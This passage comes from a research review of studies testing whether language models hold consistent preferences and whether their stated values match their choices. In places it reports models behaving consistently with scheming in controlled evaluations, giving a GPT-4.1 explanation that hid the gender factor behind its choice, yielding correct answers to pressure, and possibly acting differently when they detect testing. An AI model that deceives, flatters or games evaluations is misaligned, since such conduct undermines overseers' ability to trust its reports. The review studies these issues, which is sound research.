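Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about mixtures in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok on short stories, each about someone violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm. Each model chose which of two violations was worse. The stories came in six levels of severity and two presentation orders, which made 12 sets for each model and 60 in all. The researchers read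 the probability the model gave to each answer directly, so they did not need repeated samples.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the majority choice on every pair. Coin tosses on all 21 pairs of principles would produce a consistent ranking in only about one in 400 sets. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's majority choices fit a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets.

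But the rankings often changed with the order of the stories. Of 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which story came first, 26 produced different rankings or different violations of transitivity. In one pair, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, but it gave the same result in only three of its six comparisons.

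Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of orderings. It may seem odd that a mixture fits fewer sets than a single ranking does, since a mixture is usually more flexible. The reason is that the test for a single ranking looks only at which option wins each pair, while the test for a mixture also restricts how often it wins. Any one ordering can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However someone mixes orderings, the frequencies of those three choices can therefore add up to at most 200%. The table applies the tests to four invented patterns:

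| A over B | B over C | A over C | Do majority choices form a ranking? | Strong stochastic transitivity? | Can a mixture of orderings fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 85% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 95% | 95% | 55% | Yes | No | No |
| 65% | 65% | 35% | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, the model picks C over A 45% of the time, so the total is 95 + 95 + 45 = 235%. No mixture of preference orderings can produce that total, even though the majority choices rank A first, B second and C last.

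Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture could reproduce each set of choices exactly, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether it predicted choices better than one ordering. A mixture can pass the second test and fail the first. Wasson and colleagues also tested each set separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled across all eight combinations of wording and order, so some of its components could reflect a particular wording or order.

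Pooling choices across presentation orders can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each in one presentation order, and 40% of the time each in the other. A single preference ordering can include at most two of these three preferences, so under any mixture of orderings the three percentages total at most 200%. In the first presentation order they total 270%, so no mixture fits. Averaging the two presentation orders gives 65% for each choice, a total of 195%, which a mixture can fit.

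When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. Yet none of Gemini's 12 sets had fitted a mixture on its own, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged across presentation orders, which could have hidden the same kind of instability in their utilities.

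Wasson and colleagues recorded each answer before the model had done any reasoning. Models that work through a dilemma first may answer differently, so the results describe their immediate responses. People also change their moral choices when the order or framing changes, so this sensitivity doesn't by itself distinguish models from humans.

### Consistent choices about money

Language models are much more consistent when choosing investments. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models pairs of portfolios described by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each model replied with a single letter. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers recorded the logits, the scores a model computes for each possible next word. For the five commercial models, they estimated the logits mainly from repeated answers.

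Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Most models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, which means about one in seven of its testable trios did not form a ranking.

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

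where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the dislike of risk. Every model had a positive β, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. Qwen 3 8B, with a β of 0.0031, values them at 5.6 and 8.8 and picks the risky one. Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.0114, values them at 4.4 and 0.1 and picks the safe one. Someone who asked an assistant to invest for her without mentioning risk could get either, depending on which model it used.

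The models did worse on two tests of whether irrelevant details affect their choices. When the two portfolios were identical, many models almost always picked the same position. GPT-4o scored 0.009 on a scale where 1 means treating the two labels equally. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm when the options are the same.

The other test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, like the cherry on the diner's menu earlier. The models mostly kept their ranking of the original two portfolios, but the strength of their preference changed. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. The lowest score corresponds to the odds between the original two portfolios changing by a factor of about 15.

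Two differences help reconcile this study with Wasson and colleagues'. A simple formula can rank portfolios described by two numbers, but no obvious formula compares a betrayal with an unfair decision. Buchanan and Foster also showed each pair in both orders and subtracted the effect of position before testing transitivity, whereas Wasson and colleagues kept the orders apart and counted the differences as failures. A model can therefore have a stable ranking in a narrow area, once the effect of position is removed, and still have no stable ranking of moral principles.

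### Money pumps against language models

If a model trades on someone's behalf, inconsistent preferences can cost that person money. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes work by Chadwick and colleagues, who found they could exploit language models with money pumps like the one that cost the stamp collector 30 cents. A model that handles each trade in a separate conversation can't protect itself with Thornley's rule, because it has no record of what it has already turned down.

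Chadwick and colleagues also used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays £1.10 for tickets that together return exactly £1.

Andrews proposes using such failures to test and train models. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti states that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Afriat's theorem gives a condition of this kind for purchases, and a later result by Echenique and Saito gives one for beliefs and preferences together in choices between investments. Researchers can check these conditions using only the model's answers to invented problems, without knowing the right answers. If a model passes,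 no further test of the same answers could show it to be irrational in the theorem's sense.

Results depend on how demanding the tests are. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 divided a budget between two goods and scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 is perfect consistency. People scored lower in similar experiments. Andrews notes that tests with more goods and more budgets might reveal more violations. He also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that language models widely violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but violated them much less when they used more reasoning.

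Andrews suggests giving a model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its consistency within that role. Answers given in different roles need not agree. This makes it harder to state the question of whether a model has a single ordering, because a model can play many roles and someone has to decide which of them, if any, counts as the model itself. Even a perfectly consistent model could have bad goals.

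### Separating beliefs from costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used medical decisions to try to separate models' beliefs from their preferences. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or, in children, conditions causing fever or crying. They asked for the probability of illness in one conversation and, in another, asked the model to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

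Suppose a model diagnoses illness when it could have ruled it out. If it thinks the probability of illness is 20%, the diagnosis implies that missing an illness is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the probability is 80%, the diagnosis implies only that missing an illness is more than a quarter as bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore used the stated probabilities to find the costs of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions, assuming noisy rationality. They then measured how often the model's actual decision was the best one under its own beliefs and fitted costs:

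| Model | Patient's details only | Model's own estimate added | Correct probability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

These figures suggest substantial consistency, but some of it may be trivial. In some settings, the models almost always deferred when the prompt gave no probability. A set of penalties that assigns almost no penalty to deferring will predict those decisions very well but show little about how the model compares a missed illness with a false alarm.

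The costs also changed when the researchers added a probability to the prompt, even the model's own estimate. Models then behaved as though deferring had become more costly. If a model's costs were fixed, giving it the correct probability would change only its beliefs, and the researchers could predict how much its decisions would improve. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues fitted new costs to the decisions made after the change. A higher correlation was to be expected, because the new costs came from the same decisions they were used to explain.

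The method also assumes that models base their decisions on the probabilities they state. Adding random errors of about 10% to those probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by no more than 2.5%, so noisy reporting is unlikely to explain the results. This check would not detect a model that consistently reports one probability and acts on another. In that case, the same decisions could fit different pairs of beliefs and costs, just as the same behaviour can fit different pairs of planners and rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's work.

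### Looking for preferences inside the model

If a model's values are more than a summary of its answers, researchers might find them in its internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues looked for them with linear probes. A probe takes the numbers a model computes while processing a description, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. The researchers trained the weights so that the totals would predict the model's choices, then tested them on other choices. The probes were more accurate in larger models and in later layers, and in the largest models they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the answers.

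This shows that a model has information related to its later choices while it reads about a single outcome, before it has anything to compare it with. A model that worked out each comparison from scratch would not need this information, so the result is some evidence for an internal ranking. But the probe could be detecting something else that predicts choices, such as how favourably people write about an outcome. The variables in Alice's poker program raised the same problem.

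Buchanan and Foster's logits are a more limited kind of internal evidence. They determine the probabilities of the answers, so they measure the strength of a preference precisely, without inferring it from a sample. But they come at the end of the computation, and a model would produce them whether it ranked portfolios by a stable internal value or reacted to superficial features of each question.

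Training can change a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it picked its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training. The new preferences therefore had some influence beyond the forced choices, but even the original ordering predicted only about a third of this small model's open-ended answers. A more direct test of whether a model uses the ranking that a probe detects would be to alter the internal activity the probe measures, without retraining the model, and see whether its choices change to match.

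## What are an AI system's values when it says one thing and does another?

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked which mattered more, but their choices in thousands of dilemmas put privacy first.

To get the stated ranking, they asked each model 1,200 questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold. For the revealed ranking, they wrote AIRiskDilemmas, a set of scenarios in which an AI system must pick one of two actions. In one scenario, the AI discovers that another AI has been manipulating test results, but exposing this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A language model labelled each action with the values that support it, so exposing the manipulation counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. They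 then used Elo ratings, as in chess, to turn the wins and losses into a ranking.

The two rankings had a correlation of −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 16 values, any correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. The results therefore show no reliable relation between the rankings, and they don't show that the models do the opposite of what they say.

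The preferences are also "revealed" only in a weak sense, because the model picks between two descriptions and its choice has no consequences. The test therefore compares answers to general questions with answers to specific ones. The labels can misidentify the model's values too. If the action that protects privacy is usually also the legal one, a model that cared only about the law would appear to value privacy.

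### How the way of asking changes the gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 24 models. In some versions, a model could decline to choose by answering that two values or actions were equal, or that the choice depended on the situation. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
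|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Must choose | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no view on whether learning matters more than adaptability. If it must choose, some detail of the wording will decide between learning and adaptability, and that arbitrary choice will count as much as the firm one. If it can answer "it depends", it doesn't have to make the arbitrary choice. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general questions, so a large part of the gap in the forced-choice version may have come from comparisons where the models had no settled view.

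Some models declined nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisive choices to rank 16 values. The low correlations in the last row therefore don't show that words and choices conflict.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely helped and often made agreement worse, as it consistently did for Claude models. If the models had only failed to consider their stated values, a reminder should have helped. But the reminder represented those values poorly, because it required the models to favour the higher-ranked value however little was at stake, even though they had often answered that the priority depended on the situation.

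In an earlier study, *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured the gap differently. They asked each model 23 general questions in ten wordings, then tested whether its choices in specific scenarios followed the principle it had endorsed. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle every time and followed it in 63% of scenarios would have a gap of 0.37. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions despite being asked to choose, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

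Some of the gaps that Gu and colleagues counted aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five. They counted its refusal to swerve into two people as a deviation, but it had never agreed to sacrifice two. Another general question was whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. A model can answer yes about people without having the preference itself.

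In the partner scenarios, GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking candidate when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it talked about compatibility and never mentioned gender, although gender was the only thing the researchers had changed.

### Does the gap amount to weakness of will?

In Davidson's sense, a weak-willed person acts against her judgement about what to do in a particular case, not just against her general ranking of values. A doctor who ranks honesty above kindness isn't weak-willed if she waits until tomorrow to tell a frightened patient the full prognosis because she thinks waiting is best for this patient. A model that endorses truthfulness in general but conceals something in one dilemma could be in the same position. To find weakness of will, a tester would have to ask both which action is better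 in that dilemma and which one the model would take.

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, tries to measure weakness of will directly with what he calls the Akrasia Benchmark. It has 132 factual questions, such as the capital of France. The model first answers each one plainly. It then gets the question reworded, after about 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) of unrelated text, and under pressure to answer wrongly. The pressure might be a remark that many people say London, a wrong answer offered as a multiple-choice option, or the question "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counts only questions that the model got right at first, so ignorance can't explain the failures. The ranges below cover four methods of generating the answers:

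| Model | Correct when reworded | Correct after filler text | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |

Llama's drop under pressure is too large to be explained by new wording or distraction. But these models are small and old by current standards, and Yang calls the method preliminary and "way too simplistic". In tests of Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the remark about other people tended to affect larger models less, but results for the other kinds of pressure were mixed.

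Giving in on a fact also doesn't by itself mean acting against a value. A model that switches its answer to London may have treated other people's opinion as evidence and changed its belief, however foolishly. It also hasn't broken anything like one of Holton's resolutions, because it didn't give its first answer in order to hold out against later pressure.

Yang's other evidence does concern values. He asked 11 models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered, and all of them rejected it. Many of the same models had behaved in ways consistent with scheming in controlled tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Yang interprets this mismatch as a lapse rather than a hidden plan. But a model can condemn scheming in general without recognising that its current behaviour is scheming, and a model with a hidden plan would also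 condemn it.

### When a model doesn't use its own judgement

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) comes closer to testing judgement and action on the same case. Aggarwal asked 12 recent models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when shown only the question, and 54% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

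The models can tell that the question is unanswerable, so answering it looks like acting against better judgement. When told to classify the question before acting, they called it unknowable 90% of the time if they could see the panel. But after calling it unknowable, they gave a probability in only 4 of 910 cases (0.4%) across the versions with and without the panel. A paragraph telling them to make this check first cut the rate of answering with the panel from 54% to 10%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 48%.

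So when the models made the judgement explicitly, they acted on it. Aggarwal concludes that the models hold the judgement all along but don't use it when deciding to answer. His experiment is also compatible with the models forming no judgement until someone asks for one. In either case, the failure resembles thoughtlessness more than weakness of will.

The failure is also milder than it looks from the 54% figure. Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment, even 51%, but a forecast of 53% hardly contradicts the view that a price is unpredictable. If he counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the panel would fall to 7.5%. The effect also depended heavily on the model. In a related experiment with 24 cases, four models never gave a probability and three nearly always did, whatever they saw. Most of the change came from three Claude models, which gave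 a probability 1% of the time at first and 40% of the time when they saw the full panel, even when Aggarwal had invented every number on it.

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps between confidence and action in seven older models. They asked each model for the probability of various future events, then had it bet on those events at market odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market odds imply 75% should bet against it. No model bet consistently with its own estimates more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time.

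These models may have bet on outcomes they thought likely instead of outcomes the market had underpriced. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but both sides of a fair coin are equally likely, so the check wouldn't reveal this mistake. The bets were far from random, since each model mostly picked the same sides when the researchers changed the formula for its winnings. A systematic mistake about odds would explain that consistency as well as a failure to act on their judgements would.

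In another experiment, a user told models that their answers were wrong. The models sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in, which looks like a wish to please. But they also sometimes defended answers they had little confidence in, which a wish to please doesn't explain.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A person who strongly prefers one charity to another might put more effort into raising money for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted a utility function to each of seven models' choices between outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. These functions predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

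The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which was which:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
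| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could produce better work, since they did so when told to try hard, but a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. This is a serious problem for treating a fitted utility function as a list of goals. The models may still have values. A good translator does her best whoever benefits, and developers may have trained models to do the same. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that some outcomes do matter to them, although Zhou and Ackerman deliberately picked causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose.

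The result may also depend on the kind of task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a longer task led to a donation, how far models persisted depended on who would receive the money.

### Telling the explanations apart

A gap between what a model says and what it does has at least four possible explanations. The two prompts may bring out different dispositions, with no single standing view behind both, as could happen if the model contains a mixture of preference orderings and each prompt selects a different one. The model may have made an ordinary error. Its training may have taught it to agree with whoever is asking. Only the fourth explanation, that the model has a judgement about the case and acts against it, is weakness of will.

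These explanations predict different results if a tester changes the conditions:

| Explanation | Ask which action is better in this exact case | Allow more time to reason | Push the model the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different dispositions | The judgement matches the action | The gap may remain | Little change |
| Ordinary error | The judgement may be right and the action wrong | The gap should shrink | Little change |
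| Trained agreeableness | The judgement gives way as well | The gap lasts while the pressure does | The mistakes reverse |
| Weakness of will | The model maintains its judgement and acts against it | The gap can remain | Depends on what tempts the model |

Asking a model which action is better can change what it then does. Gu and colleagues put each question in a fresh conversation because a model that has just stated a principle tends to stick to it. This may be partly why Aggarwal's models declined to answer after writing that the question was unknowable. A tester could avoid this effect by giving two copies of a model the same scenario, asking the first which action is better and telling the second to act. If the second copy didn't take the action the first judged better, the tester would still need evidence, perhaps from the second copy's internal activity, that it had made the same judgement.

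None of these studies provides clear evidence of weakness of will. Aggarwal's four cases come closest, but four slips in 910 could easily be ordinary errors.

Ordinary error can be hard to distinguish from a difference in values. An agent that overfishes a shared lake may care little about the other users, or it may look only one round ahead and fail to see that the fish will run out. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together. Its model gives each agent weights for its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also estimates how much the agent discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the best option, and how prone it is to repeat its last move or choose regardless of value.

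Abels and colleagues had language-model agents play three games about sharing costs and resources and take 15 standard tests of economic preferences. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games. But a model fitted to an agent's play in one game helped to predict its play in the others, so the agents were not simply reacting to each prompt separately. The division between values and errors still depends on a normative assumption, because the researchers chose which errors to allow.

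### When to trust words and when to trust deeds

An auditor who wants to predict what a system will do should rely on its actions in conditions as close as possible to real use. Chiu and colleagues found that models' rankings were more consistent across different kinds of dilemma than across different wordings of the general questions. Even so, a choice between two described actions is a weaker guide than a record of searches, bets or finished work. An auditor who checks only stated probabilities could also miss changes in behaviour. In Aggarwal's results, the market panel moved the models' average forecast only 3 points further from 50%, but the rate at which they answered at all rose by 48 points.

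What a system says is better evidence than what it does of which standards it can recognise and apply when asked. This evidence helps people repair failures. Aggarwal's models could identify an unknowable question, so a short instruction to check for one removed most of the problem. The instruction wouldn't help a model that couldn't identify such questions.

To find out why a system made a choice, an auditor should treat its explanation as a hypothesis and test it. GPT-4.1's explanation for Kate's choice was compatibility, and only the comparison with Peter showed that gender had played a part.

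An auditor looking for deception needs records of both what a system says and what it does, since a system that misrepresents its values would look fine on its words alone. A mismatch should prompt further tests, because it could also come from a forced choice, a misunderstood bet or an answer meant to please the questioner. A match is only modest reassurance if the system could tell that it was being tested, since it might have adjusted its actions as well as its words.
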